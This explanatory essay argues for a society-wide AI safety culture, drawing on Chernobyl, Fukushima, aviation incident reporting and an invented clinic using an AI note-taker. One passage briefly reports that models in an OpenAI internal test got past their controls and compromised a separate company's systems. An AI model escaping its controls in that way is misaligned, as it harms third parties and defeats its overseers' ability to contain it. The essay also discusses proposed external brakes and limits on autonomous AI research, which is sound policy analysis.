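# A Whole-of-Society Safety Culture for AI: Users, Education, Civil Society and Regulators

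## What is a safety culture, and how does it differ from compliance?

A safety culture is the shared values, beliefs and habits that determine how seriously people treat safety in practice. Nuclear safety experts coined the term after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and other hazardous industries, including aviation, later adopted it. It has mostly described single organisations, such as a power plant or an airline. A whole-of-society safety culture for artificial intelligence (AI) would extend the idea to the companies that build AI systems, the organisations and people that use them, and regulators, schools, courts and campaigners.

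### From Chernobyl to a definition

In April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine lost control of a reactor during a test, and the explosion spread radioactive material over much of Europe. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reviewed the accident that year and introduced the phrase "safety culture" in its summary. INSAG at first put most of the blame on the operators. After more information came out, it treated the reactor's design as the main cause in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993), but it still found that safety culture had been poor. rstuartcih's blog post *Safety Culture in the News* (2019) reproduces the official verdict that safety culture was deficient throughout the Soviet organisations that designed, operated and regulated nuclear power.

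The operators at Chernobyl put the reactor into a dangerously unstable state. But according to Aerossurance's *Chernobyl*, a thirty-year retrospective, in several vital respects they broke no rule, because nobody had written one. Nor had anyone told the operating organisation how hazardous this type of reactor became at low power. Compliance therefore could not protect them from dangers that the rules did not cover.

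INSAG defined its phrase "safety culture" only in 1991, five years after the Chernobyl accident. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) describes it as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that, "as an overriding priority", nuclear plant safety issues receive "the attention warranted by ...". INSAG deliberately paired characteristics with attitudes so that the term would cover structures (who answers for what, whether there are enough staff, what earns praise) as well as states of mind. Managers build these structures and staff respond to them. The sociologist Susan Silbey has since criticised much talk of safety culture for focusing on the attitudes of front-line workers and neglecting power and resources, a narrower idea than INSAG's.

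INSAG wanted individuals to have, above all, a "questioning attitude". Before starting a task, a worker asks what could go wrong, what would follow if it did, and whether she knows enough to proceed. INSAG expected every organisation to respond, "But this is what we do already", so it attached a long list of questions for self-examination. The IAEA later broadened the definition of safety culture beyond power plants. Its 2016 wording, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, covers issues of "protection and safety" in general.

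The other widely used definition comes from the study of organisations in general. Reason (1997), a psychologist whose work on accidents shaped the field, adopted an older account of organisational culture. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024), a paper from the European air traffic body EUROCONTROL, gives that account in full. It defines a culture as "shared values (what is important) and beliefs (how things work)", which interact with an organisation's structures and control systems to produce norms of behaviour, or "the way we do things around here".

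The two definitions differ on whether an organisation can lack a safety culture. INSAG described an ideal, so a plant that neglects safety has no safety culture. Under the shared-values definition, every organisation has one, "but some are better than others", according to *Safety culture* (2021), a booklet from CASA, the Australian aviation regulator. People mix the two definitions in everyday speech, and those who complain that a hospital "has no safety culture" usually mean that it has a poor one.

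### The four parts of an informed culture

Reason argued in *Achieving a safe culture* that a safe culture is an informed culture, in which the people running a hazardous operation know where its dangers currently lie. Serious accidents are too rare to supply that knowledge, so most of it has to come from small errors and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), which often only the people on the spot see. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), a review of US aviation safety, lists the four parts on which Reason's informed culture depends: a reporting culture, a just culture, a flexible culture and a learning culture.

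In a reporting culture, people report incidents, including their own mistakes. For *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories*, Vijayan (2025) interviewed fifteen laboratory workers who handle infectious agents, and twelve described workplaces where people reported only serious incidents. In one case, a worker without safety goggles was lifting HIV samples out of liquid nitrogen when the vials burst and drops went into the worker's eyes. The worker feared a scolding and hesitated even to tell the supervisor, until a colleague insisted. Vijayan recruited the interviewees from personal contacts, so the study illustrates how silence arises but cannot measure how common it is. By contrast, five aviation workers in the same study described an industry where failing to report breaks the law.

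The second part, a just culture, addresses that fear. People can report honest mistakes without punishment, but recklessness and intentional harm still bring sanctions. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, made a just culture a precondition of reporting and stressed that staff need a shared understanding of which acts will be punished. INSAG took a similar position in 1991, saying that managers should learn from errors and discipline people for gross negligence or repeated deficiency, but never in a way that teaches staff to hide errors. Trust in such a system develops slowly. In Vijayan's study, one supervisor encouraged reports from the start, but the team still took two to three years to stop seeing them as negative.

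A flexible culture is one that can change a procedure when the procedure itself helps to cause errors. A hospital ward would show it by moving its drug round after noticing that the set time coincides with visiting hours and constant interruptions. Some organisations have little room for this. When the safety office of the US Federal Aviation Administration surveyed its own staff in 2023, officials reported a strong just and reporting culture, but, as the National Academies relate, they were unsure how much flexibility the office could have, since specific rules and limited resources fix much of what it does. (Only 37% of the staff responded, so even the good news needs some caution.)

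In a learning culture, an organization draws the right lesson from what people report and acts on it. Another of Vijayan's interviewees described a laboratory that failed to do this. Senior staff had taught newcomers to fill centrifuge tubes by eye, although the correct procedure was to balance them by weighing, and the centrifuge eventually exploded. Colleagues blamed the last person to use it. The laboratory then introduced a booking system, which did nothing about unbalanced tubes and which most users ignored.

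Reason thought that a lasting culture with these parts can be built, but only slowly, through persistent and fairly ordinary practical measures. An organisation that has just been through a disaster may embrace safety fervently but lapse soon afterwards.

### Compliance, and a clinic with an AI note-taker

Compliance means doing what a law, standard or policy requires, and being able to show it. It can be part of a safety culture. INSAG listed following procedures among the marks of a prudent worker, adding only that good practices are "not sufficient if applied mechanically". But an organisation can have one without the other, as an invented case shows.

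Doctors at a hypothetical clinic use an AI note-taker, which listens to consultations and drafts entries for patients' records. The rules require the clinic to obtain each patient's consent, have a data-protection contract with the supplier, train its staff, and have a doctor sign every note. One day a patient says she takes fifteen milligrams of a drug, and the software writes fifty.

A merely compliant clinic has its consent forms, contract and training certificates in order. But its doctors sign each AI-written note a few seconds after it appears, because the partners count patients per hour. One doctor happens to notice the mistaken fifty and corrects it but tells nobody, and the next doctor who encounters the same error signs the note. Accepting wrong AI output in this way is called overreliance, and an auditor checking the files would find no sign of it.

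Suppose instead that the doctors read each draft back to the patient, keep a shared list of the software's mistakes, and have told the supplier about numbers that sound alike, so they catch the fifty. But nobody has asked the patients whether they mind being recorded, and no contract limits what the supplier may do with the recordings. This clinic is careful without being compliant. Its staff watch for wrong doses, a danger they can see, but miss the privacy risk, which lawmakers had learned about from other cases. Rules pass that knowledge on to people who haven't had the experience. They also give something to check to outsiders, who would otherwise have only the clinic's word.

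A clinic can have both compliance and a safety culture. Such a clinic has the consent forms and the contract, and its doctors read notes before they sign them. When its list of errors shows a pattern with doses, the manager turns the tool off for prescriptions until the supplier has explained the fault. Under its just culture, a doctor who signed a wrong note unread at the end of a twelve-hour shift reports it and suffers no penalty, but a colleague who ignores a warning and sets up a shortcut that automatically signs every draft faces discipline. A clinic can also have neither, as when a doctor records consultations with a free app on a private phone and pastes the result into the record, and the manager prefers not to know.

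An inspector who sees only paperwork cannot tell a clinic that signs without reading from one that does everything properly. The organisational theorist Edgar Schein's account of culture, summarised by the National Academies, helps to explain why. Schein separated visible artefacts, such as how an organisation rewards and punishes, from the values it professes and the shared assumptions that people rarely put into words. A signed form is evidence only about the artefacts, which are the easiest of the three to change. Assumptions are the hardest.

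AI is already prone to the gap between compliance and safety culture. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) compared AI with past industrial disasters and listed "symbolic compliance" as a cultural hazard, along with permanent rush and standards that are easy to game. They extend this criticism to much current auditing and documentation of AI models, which they see as rituals that nobody has shown to reduce risk. Their argument rests on analogy with other industries, so it supports a warning about such paperwork more than a judgment of any particular audit.

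### Where "whole-of-society" comes from

A whole-of-society approach gives government, companies, civil society, professions and the public each a part in managing a risk. The phrase took hold in planning for pandemics and other emergencies. In *Whole-of-society pandemic readiness*, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2009) explained that hospitals depend on other people's work. A hospital needs water, the waterworks needs electricity and treatment chemicals, and the chemicals need healthy drivers to deliver them. No single agency can prepare for all of that, so WHO assigned parts to government, business and civil society, with central government leading and coordinating. WHO acknowledged that the guidance rested on expert opinion and was "not evidence-based".

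The US Federal Emergency Management Agency developed a similar idea called "Whole Community". *The Legacy of the Pandemic Preparedness Regime* (Bourrier and Deml, 2022) reviewed what became of both and concluded that governments never fully put the approach into practice during COVID-19. It also notes that a 2019 index ranked the United States and the United Kingdom as the two best-prepared countries, and that both went on to record some of the worst excess mortality. Much as with the clinic's certificates, having plans on file did not predict performance.

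Safety culture was conceived for single organisations, so extending it to a whole society means accounting for how people and organisations depend on one another. However careful the clinic's doctors are, they still depend on a supplier that tests its software, a regulator that hears about faults, and patients who know that they may object. INSAG partly recognised this in 1991, when it extended safety culture to designers, researchers and regulators and wrote of "national climates" in which safety is an everyday concern. Two later international texts went further. The International Labour Organization's *Convention (No.187) concerning the Promotional Framework for Occupational Safety and Health* (2006), a treaty, defines a "national preventative safety and health culture" in which government, employers and workers take part. The nearest precedent for a digital technology is a set of voluntary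 guidelines from 2002, in which the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, called for a "culture of security" among everyone who develops, provides or uses information systems.

### What survives the extension

Half of INSAG's concept is a framework that managers build, but a society has no managers, gives its members no common training and cannot dismiss anyone. Road safety researchers met this problem early. In *How Can the Safety Culture Perspective be Applied to Road Traffic?*, Nævestad and Bjørnskau (2011) asked what sort of group could have a traffic safety culture. They judged nations and local communities too mixed to qualify and found peer groups more promising. In *Advancing Traffic Safety Culture*, a later paper from an EU-funded project, Nævestad, Wennberg and colleagues settle on any "meaningfully defined group", and include road authorities, insurers and campaign organisations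 as well as drivers.

The idea of shared values and beliefs still applies, then, but to each group separately. It makes sense to speak of the safety culture of radiologists, a software company or a sixth-form class, but much less sense to speak of a single safety culture for a country. The idea of a questioning attitude also still applies, since anyone can ask what might go wrong, although nobody can make sure that everyone has learned enough to ask it well.

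"Overriding priority" is even harder to apply to a whole society. A plant manager can order that safety comes before output, but a free society has no such ranking, and the OECD insisted that security remain compatible with the free flow of information and other democratic values. Only parts of the managers' framework exist in a society, and different bodies control them. Legislators set duties, professional bodies can strike off a doctor, and large buyers can write conditions into contracts. Of Reason's four parts, reporting and learning need somebody to receive the reports and send the lessons back. A just culture needs legal backing, because a clinic can promise its own staff fair treatment but cannot bind a court or a licensing board. Flexibility needs someone with the authority to change a rule that many separate organisations follow.

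Clear responsibility is the part of safety culture most at risk in a whole-of-society approach. INSAG told managers to check that duties had no gaps or overlaps and "no problems of shared responsibilities", and held that the primary responsibility for safety lies with the organisation running the plant, not its regulator. A whole-of-society approach shares responsibility by design, and companies can exploit that. *Public-Private Partnerships With Unhealthy Commodity Industries* cites evidence that alcohol and food businesses have used whole-of-society language to justify a seat in policymaking, and Kroll and colleagues warn that common approaches to AI safety push responsibility down to front-line developers and consumers. The ILO and the OECD guard against this by tying duties to roles. Under the OECD guidelines, suppliers must address security in their products and distribute updates, while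 end users mostly choose and configure what they are given. Under INSAG's later principle of "institutional strength in depth", industry, regulator and stakeholders should likewise remain separate, each strong and open to challenge.

### Development, use and engagement

Roles in AI fall under three activities. The first is development, in which organisations called developers build models and systems. EU law calls the one that puts a system on the market the "provider". A handful of developers build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and many others build products on those models, as the note-taker's supplier probably does. The second activity is use, which involves two parties with unequal power. The clinic is a deployer, an organisation that puts an AI system to work, and it decides which tool to buy and how many minutes a doctor has to check a note. The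 doctor is a user, who works with the system but often has no say in either decision. The patient may never use the software but bears the consequences of the wrong dose.

Engagement means taking part in decisions about which AI systems are acceptable, on what conditions, and who answers when they fail. Regulators and legislators do this as part of their job. Patient groups, trade unions, journalists, researchers and people who bring lawsuits do it through pressure and argument, usually without access to the systems. Schools, universities and professional bodies contribute to all three activities because they train engineers, doctors and citizens. The same person may have several roles. A doctor who signs notes may also sit on a committee that writes guidance for the profession, and what she can reasonably do about a faulty AI note-taker differs between the two roles.

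## Why would AI safety depend on anyone outside the companies?

The argument that AI safety depends on people outside the companies rests on three premises. First, harm arises from the way a model, a workplace, its users and the surrounding rules interact. Second, developers cannot see or control all of these, even though they build the models and know them best. Third, companies under competitive pressure tend to discount bad news unless outsiders can make them take it seriously. If these premises hold, safety needs outside parties strong enough to notice trouble and act on it.

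### Harm without a broken part

The first premise comes from systems safety, a branch of engineering that treats accidents as products of a whole system of people, machines and incentives. Kroll and colleagues explain that accidents can happen even when every part meets its specification, which is what engineers usually check. Safety researchers therefore call safety an "emergent" property, meaning that it belongs to the parts in combination. A model's score on a benchmark (a standard test) describes only one part of the system.

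Their clearest AI example is a model that US health providers used to pick out patients for extra care. Its developers used the cost of each patient's treatment to measure how ill the patient was. Because of wider inequalities, Black patients spend far less on care than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. The developers had worried explicitly about bias, but they missed it because they looked for it in the model rather than in their use of cost to measure need.

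The clinic's AI note-taker is a small example of this. The mistaken "fifty" becomes a wrong dose only if the doctor has only a few seconds to read the note, the pharmacy accepts the figure and the patient never sees it. Changing any of these conditions could prevent the harm, but the developer controls only the software.

Some harms do come mostly from the model. A model that explains how to make a poison is dangerous in any workplace. Kroll and colleagues accept that testing models is necessary, so their argument shows that good models are not enough, but it is no reason to care less about having good models.

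### What a developer can see

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), a policy paper published in December, uses the second premise to argue for involving other parties. It says frontier safety "cannot rest with model developers alone", because the firms that supply computing power, run platforms, build applications and deploy them each see different risks and control different safeguards. In the clinic's case, the developer knows how it trained the model, and the supplier can see which drug names the software confuses across all its customers. The clinic knows how many minutes a doctor has for each patient, and only the patient knows for certain what dose she takes.

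Developers could fix part of this problem by asking for error reports and writing into their contracts how customers may use the tool. But a developer that watched every consultation to see how doctors behave would create a serious privacy problem, and it still could not give those doctors more time.

Knowledge often fails to reach the people who use AI, too. Kroll and colleagues point out that professionals who must catch a machine's mistakes need information about its risks, which the tool may not provide or may even obscure. If a medical chatbot recommends a drug the patient should not take, the nurse whose job was to check it gets the blame, an example of what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

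### Bad news under competitive pressure

A company can see a danger and still not act on it. Kroll and colleagues cite Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk staff ran a stress test and found that rising interest rates would hurt its bond holdings. The staff responded by changing the assumptions in the risk model. About two and a half years later, as rates rose, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed.

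Kroll and colleagues recommend that companies appoint internal critics, but they also report experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was insincere or colleagues treated it as a formality. Sincere dissent can also fail. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, a few engineers had warned repeatedly about launching in the cold, but the launch went ahead because of pressure at NASA and its contractor. Critics need protection, access to information and some real power over the decision. An outsider whose pay and promotion the company does not control is more likely to keep that protection, though usually less likely to get the information.

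Some people who have worked at AI companies also doubt that the companies should be left to themselves. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September from Anthropic, a frontier developer, having earlier worked at its rival OpenAI, and said that "neither company is acting responsibly". One resignation is not enough to judge a company's culture, but days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and countries to pace frontier development and bring in more outside observers. OpenAI has also written that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing frontier risks, and that independent verification and democratically accountable standards should replace this arrangement.

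Outsiders are not automatically better than companies at ensuring safety. Kroll and colleagues recount how Boeing assured regulators that a new subsystem on its 737 MAX-8 airliner was safe because it had worked on a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. A regulator that takes the company's word adds little protection, so the case for outside oversight depends heavily on what makes an outside party strong.

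### Fukushima and institutional strength in depth

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan had an advanced nuclear industry and an experienced regulator, and an international team had reviewed its regulatory system in 2007. Most of the early lessons experts drew concerned engineering and operations. INSAG, the panel that had coined "safety culture" after Chernobyl, thought these lessons left out the institutions.

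The panel, by then called the International Nuclear Safety Group, set out its answer in 2017 in *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems* (INSAG-27), which draws on two inquiries. The IAEA had found a basic assumption in Japan that the country's plants were safe, so organisations and their staff tended not to challenge the level of safety. A commission of the Japanese parliament had traced the root causes to culture and institutions. The group concluded that rigorous standards protect nobody unless the institutions around a plant apply them diligently.

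Its remedy, "institutional strength in depth", adapts a principle of military strategy, by which a defender relies on several different forces so that one defeat does not decide the outcome. The group identified three sub-systems that should each help to prevent an accident:

- The nuclear industry, which has four layers of its own. The operator and designer review their own work, the country's other nuclear companies hold them to account, foreign operators send review teams, and bodies from outside the industry, such as the IAEA, do the same.
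- The regulator, which has similar layers of internal checking and outside review, and which can stop a plant from operating.
- The stakeholders, who include workers, neighbours, the wider public, the media, campaign groups, shareholders and parliament.

Government writes the laws that give all three their powers, including freedom of information laws, and is accountable for the system as a whole.

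The group calls an institution strong if it has "an inner strength to encourage and welcome challenge", challenges others in turn, considers their advice, and has the competence and capacity to do its job. By this definition, a rich company that silences its critics is weak, and so is a regulator with wide powers but no engineers. The group also applies the idea inside the operating company. It wants safety inspectors outside the chain of command that runs the plant, who report separately to the chief executive, and a board that visibly puts nuclear safety before profits and share value.

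The group valued the public's involvement because an operator and a regulator that must explain themselves at public meetings, and answer questions from people who live near the plant, have a constant reason to keep safety in mind. It acknowledged that most members of the public cannot judge a reactor design. It also warned that some people would misuse the information they received, but said this was no reason to release less of it.

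Independence matters because a system of several institutions is only as robust as its protection against a failure that affects them all. A regulator that shares the industry's assumptions repeats the industry's judgement without testing it. The group still did not want regulators to be isolated from industry. A regulator has to talk constantly with the companies it oversees, and its own conduct can improve or damage their safety culture.

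As in 1991, the group left primary responsibility for safety with the operator. The regulator has primary responsibility for independent oversight, which stakeholder involvement does not replace. The group thought an operator must also lead on safety among its suppliers, because otherwise duties spread so widely that "no single entity feels responsible". The other parties act when those closer to the plant fail. A regulator can shut down a careless operator, and if the regulator is careless too, the public can apply political pressure.

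All this rests on expert judgement applied to one accident. The group did not compare countries that have strong institutions in all three places with countries that lack them, so its work doesn't show how much safety each one adds. Its scheme also needs some adjustment for AI. A nuclear plant has a licensed operator who answers for the whole site, but a developer, a software supplier and a clinic each run part of the note-taker. The nearest equivalent would give each primary responsibility for what it controls. For example, the developer would answer for training and testing the model, and the clinic for how much time a doctor has to check a note.

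### What several checks are worth

An example with invented numbers shows why independence matters. Suppose the supplier, the clinic and a regulator each test the note-taker, and each test misses 10% of its faults. If the misses are unrelated, a fault escapes all three tests with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, so about ten out of 10,000 faults get through.

Now suppose that all three test the software on the same kind of recording, with clear speakers in a quiet room, and that 5% of faults appear only with mumbling or background noise. None of the tests can find those faults. The other 95% still go through three unrelated checks, so the share of all faults that escapes is 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001), or about 5.1%.

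| Checks | Shared blind spot | Faults missed out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One | None | 1,000 |
| Three | None | 10 |
| Three | 5% of faults | About 510 |
| Four | 5% of faults | About 501 |
| Three | 2.5% of faults | About 260 |

Because the checks share a blind spot, they miss about fifty times as many faults as they otherwise would. A fourth check of the same kind would catch only nine more faults, while halving the blind spot would catch 250 more. A ward nurse who tries the software during visiting hours may therefore improve safety more than another laboratory that repeats the standard test.

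Kroll and colleagues criticise managers in real organisations for multiplying small probabilities of failure, often supplied by a component's manufacturer, and then ignoring the tiny result. This calculation is optimistic because it leaves out interactions between parts and assumes that people will maintain the equipment and keep following procedures that seem unnecessary. Extra checks can also create problems, because the people who carry them out have to coordinate. At Fukushima, the industry, the regulator and the public shared a blind spot because they all believed that Japanese nuclear plants were safe.

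### Who wants a wider effort

By late 2026, AI companies, academics and campaigners were calling for safety work outside the laboratories, often called "resilience", meaning a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They disagreed about what the companies should be required to do.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, lists resilience as one of its five principles. In a policy agenda published in June, OpenAI (2026) promises to work with "other companies, ecosystems, governments, and society" on the new risks that AI brings. It supports AI literacy in schools and wants a US law requiring a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate the most capable models. Once a comprehensive federal framework exists, OpenAI would like it to override state laws on the same frontier risks.

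The non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, funds work on resilience. Its *Resilience in the age of AI* mentions protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures. The foundation also plans to help important organisations that cannot afford the cybersecurity defences that large companies buy. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) puts the foundation's commitment to "societal resilience" at $25 billion.

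Microsoft puts more weight on legal compulsion. It wants laws requiring governments to test frontier-defining models before release, and it wants governments to set graduated limits on AI systems that carry out AI research with little human direction. Suppliers of large amounts of computing power would have to check who their customers are, much as banks do. Every AI agent, meaning a system that acts on its own over many steps, would have an accountable owner and only the permissions its task requires. Microsoft also proposes an externally controlled brake that can pause or terminate the most consequential systems. It calls for societal resilience in addition to these duties because it expects powerful capabilities to spread and safeguards to sometimes fail.

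In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also favour resilience, but for different reasons. They announced a non-profit research organisation, STABL, and argued that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They see alignment, the effort to make a model pursue the goals its designers intend, as only one of many defences, and resilience as the most neglected. They also want to reform institutions, and they criticise both those who expect superintelligence to sweep institutions aside and those who would preserve them unchanged. An earlier essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, sets out the downsides of measures such as restricting which models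 companies may release. Microsoft treats resilience as a supplement to strict rules for developers, while Kapoor and Narayanan treat it partly as an alternative to the most drastic of those rules.

Other proposals focus on particular parts of society. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that the operators of US critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2025), a largely Chinese study with a co-leader from Cambridge, calls for a UN-centred system because risks cross borders and are hard to contain with one country's rules. It counts about 400 documented AI incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024, although wider use and heavier news coverage would raise the count even if AI became no more dangerous.

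Experts outside the industry have also asked for deep institutional change. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in the United States, collects their essays. The centre heard from 386 people, but its *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements* describes the exercise as non-scientific, with a non-random sample, so the results cannot show how common these views are among experts. Walther (2026) argues in *Tech Companies Can’t Stop an AI Apocalypse Alone* that society cannot rely on a handful of companies to prevent catastrophe.

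### Do the gravest risks arise out of the public's reach?

A sceptic may accept that people outside the companies help keep AI note-takers safe, but deny that they can help prevent a catastrophe. Only a few laboratories build frontier models, and the most dangerous decisions may concern systems that the public has never used. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, predicted that within two to ten years AI would enter a loop of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. If that happened inside a company, a doctor's habit of reading notes or a pupil's lessons in AI literacy would make almost no difference.

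Kapoor and colleagues doubt that the loop is so close. They see AI progressing rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify, but a growing gap between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. In their first tests, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the tests regularly with improved models, which is sensible because their few results could soon be out of date.

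There is a case for involving outside parties whether or not that forecast proves right. Regulators and independent testers can influence a laboratory directly, and so can its own employees if the law protects them when they speak out. Microsoft's proposed limits on autonomous AI research target the loop that the AI Futures Project fears. The effects of a laboratory's failure can also spread beyond it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how models in an internal test got past their controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a separate company. OpenAI concluded that governments should require developers, hosting services, deployers and users to secure the systems they control.

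The objection does hold against a version of whole-of-society safety that relies mainly on users' habits. Those habits matter most for overreliance, fraud and everyday mistakes, and least for what a laboratory does with an unreleased model. School curricula also take years to change, so if the shortest forecasts for advanced AI are right, most of the useful outside pressure will have to come from institutions that already exist.

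### Does resilience move the cost to the public?

Other critics suspect that "resilience" is a euphemism for making everyone else deal with AI's harms. *Altman to humanity* (2026), published by Resilience, a programme of the non-profit Post Carbon Institute, summarises the message of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in its headline as "Accept some bad things to get benefits of AI". The article argues that current AI has far fewer benefits than the industry promises. The objection about harms does not depend on that judgement, because even a very useful technology can harm people who never agreed to bear the harm.

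Kroll and colleagues recall that early factory owners and machine designers blamed injuries on workers who misused the machines. They see a similar shifting of blame in AI when companies leave safety to users or to a "human in the loop", a person who must approve what the system does.

Defenders of resilience can reply that some defences have to be built where the damage would fall. A hospital must repair its own computers, no matter who makes them easier to attack, and no rule for American developers will recall a model that anyone can already download. Who pays for this work is a separate question. The OpenAI Foundation's billions cover part of the cost, but the foundation gives voluntarily, so it chooses the purposes and may stop. A levy or a legal duty would leave the companies less choice. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have also been reluctant to invest in resilience,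 and ask why.

INSAG-27 gives outsiders a role but leaves primary responsibility with the operator, and that standard can be used to tell the two kinds of proposal apart. A plan to add AI literacy lessons meets it only if the plan also keeps or strengthens the developer's duties. OpenAI's agenda is harder to judge. The company asks for mandatory federal evaluations, which would add to developers' duties, but also for the removal of state laws on the same risks, so the net effect on those duties depends on how strong the federal law turns out to be.

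Factory safety eventually improved partly because machine design changed. Kroll and colleagues quote a 1915 principle under which a machine would not run until its operator had carried out the step that made it safe. The note-taker's supplier could likewise make the software hold back any note containing a dose until the doctor has confirmed the figure with the patient. The supplier would pay for that change, and the clinic would no longer have to rely on a tired doctor remembering to check.

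## How did aviation spread responsibility for safety across an industry?

US commercial aviation divided the work of safety decades before nuclear experts wrote about institutional strength in depth. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes and enforces the rules, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. NASA collects confidential reports of mistakes, and a joint team of companies, unions and government agencies chooses which dangers to work on. Flying in the United States became much safer under this system, but the system did not prevent the Boeing 737 MAX crashes or the 2025 collision near Washington that killed 67 people.

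### A regulator and a separate investigator

The FAA certifies aircraft, airlines, pilots and mechanics. It can fine people who break its rules or suspend their certificates, which stops a pilot from flying. It also runs air traffic control through its Air Traffic Organization, so it has to oversee its own work there. In 2004 it created an internal office to do so.

The NTSB is a separate federal agency. Its chair told Congress that its task is to establish the facts and probable cause of every civil aviation accident and serious incident in the country (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). The board publishes its findings and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them, so it publicly grades the replies it receives. It calls a reply "unacceptable" if the agency receiving the recommendation disagrees with it, offers an alternative that would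 not solve the problem, or takes too long (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*).

Separating accident investigation from regulation matters most when the regulator contributed to an accident. The NTSB did not write the FAA's rules or draw its air routes, so it has no past decisions of its own to defend. The drawback is that the investigators, who understand the accident best, cannot require anyone to act on their findings.

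### Confidential reports and the penalty waiver

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in poor visibility. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

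The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975. It soon concluded that people would report more freely to somebody else, since the FAA could punish them for what they admitted. It chose NASA, which according to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* had no regulatory or enforcement authority and wanted the data for research on human error. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 with FAA funding. Its analysts are mostly active and retired pilots, retired controllers and retired mechanics. NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

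Anyone may report, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators. A report can describe something that went wrong or a hazard that has not yet caused trouble. Reporters get two kinds of protection, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. The FAA will neither ask NASA who filed a report nor use a report to punish anyone. But it may learn of the same event in another way, for example from radar. In that case it can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the case meets four conditions:

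- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct showing that the person lacks the qualifications or competence for the job.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in any enforcement action during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

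The FAA may still record a violation, so a pilot who avoids a penalty this way cannot count on doing so again for five years. The protection also does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA forwards accident reports to the NTSB and the FAA, and reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, with the names still on them. Air traffic controllers have a separate reporting programme with its own terms. Together these rules put a just culture in writing, so a pilot can work out before reporting whether a mistake qualifies, without having to guess how forgiving a particular manager will be.

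Two NASA analysts read each report within five working days and decide how urgent it is, and one of them may telephone the reporter to clear up details. The reporter's name and contact details appear only on an identification strip at the top of the form. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it as a receipt without keeping a copy, so only the reporter has proof of who filed the report. Analysts remove anything else that could identify the people involved, and NASA eventually destroys the original. Fewer than 20% of reports go into the public database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. The FAA knows of no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

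If a report describes a fixable hazard, such as a confusing chart or a faulty navigation beacon, the analysts send an anonymous alert to the organisation in charge of it, but they cannot order a repair. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes a 2023 alert about taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the area met the standards but that bad weather could make the markings hard to identify. It agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge.

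ASRS received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, as Billings recorded at the time, and 8,846 in February 2026 alone. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent just over half of the February reports. Since 1976, ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Many of the reports that didn't lead to alerts were still useful, because researchers and rule-makers look for patterns in them. In 1981, for example, they helped shape the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from unrelated talk and tasks at critical stages of a flight.

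The growth in reports is harder to interpret. It could mean that flying became more dangerous, people came to trust the system, or reporting became easier, since airlines can now send NASA copies of reports from their internal systems. The waiver also gives pilots a selfish reason to report. NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

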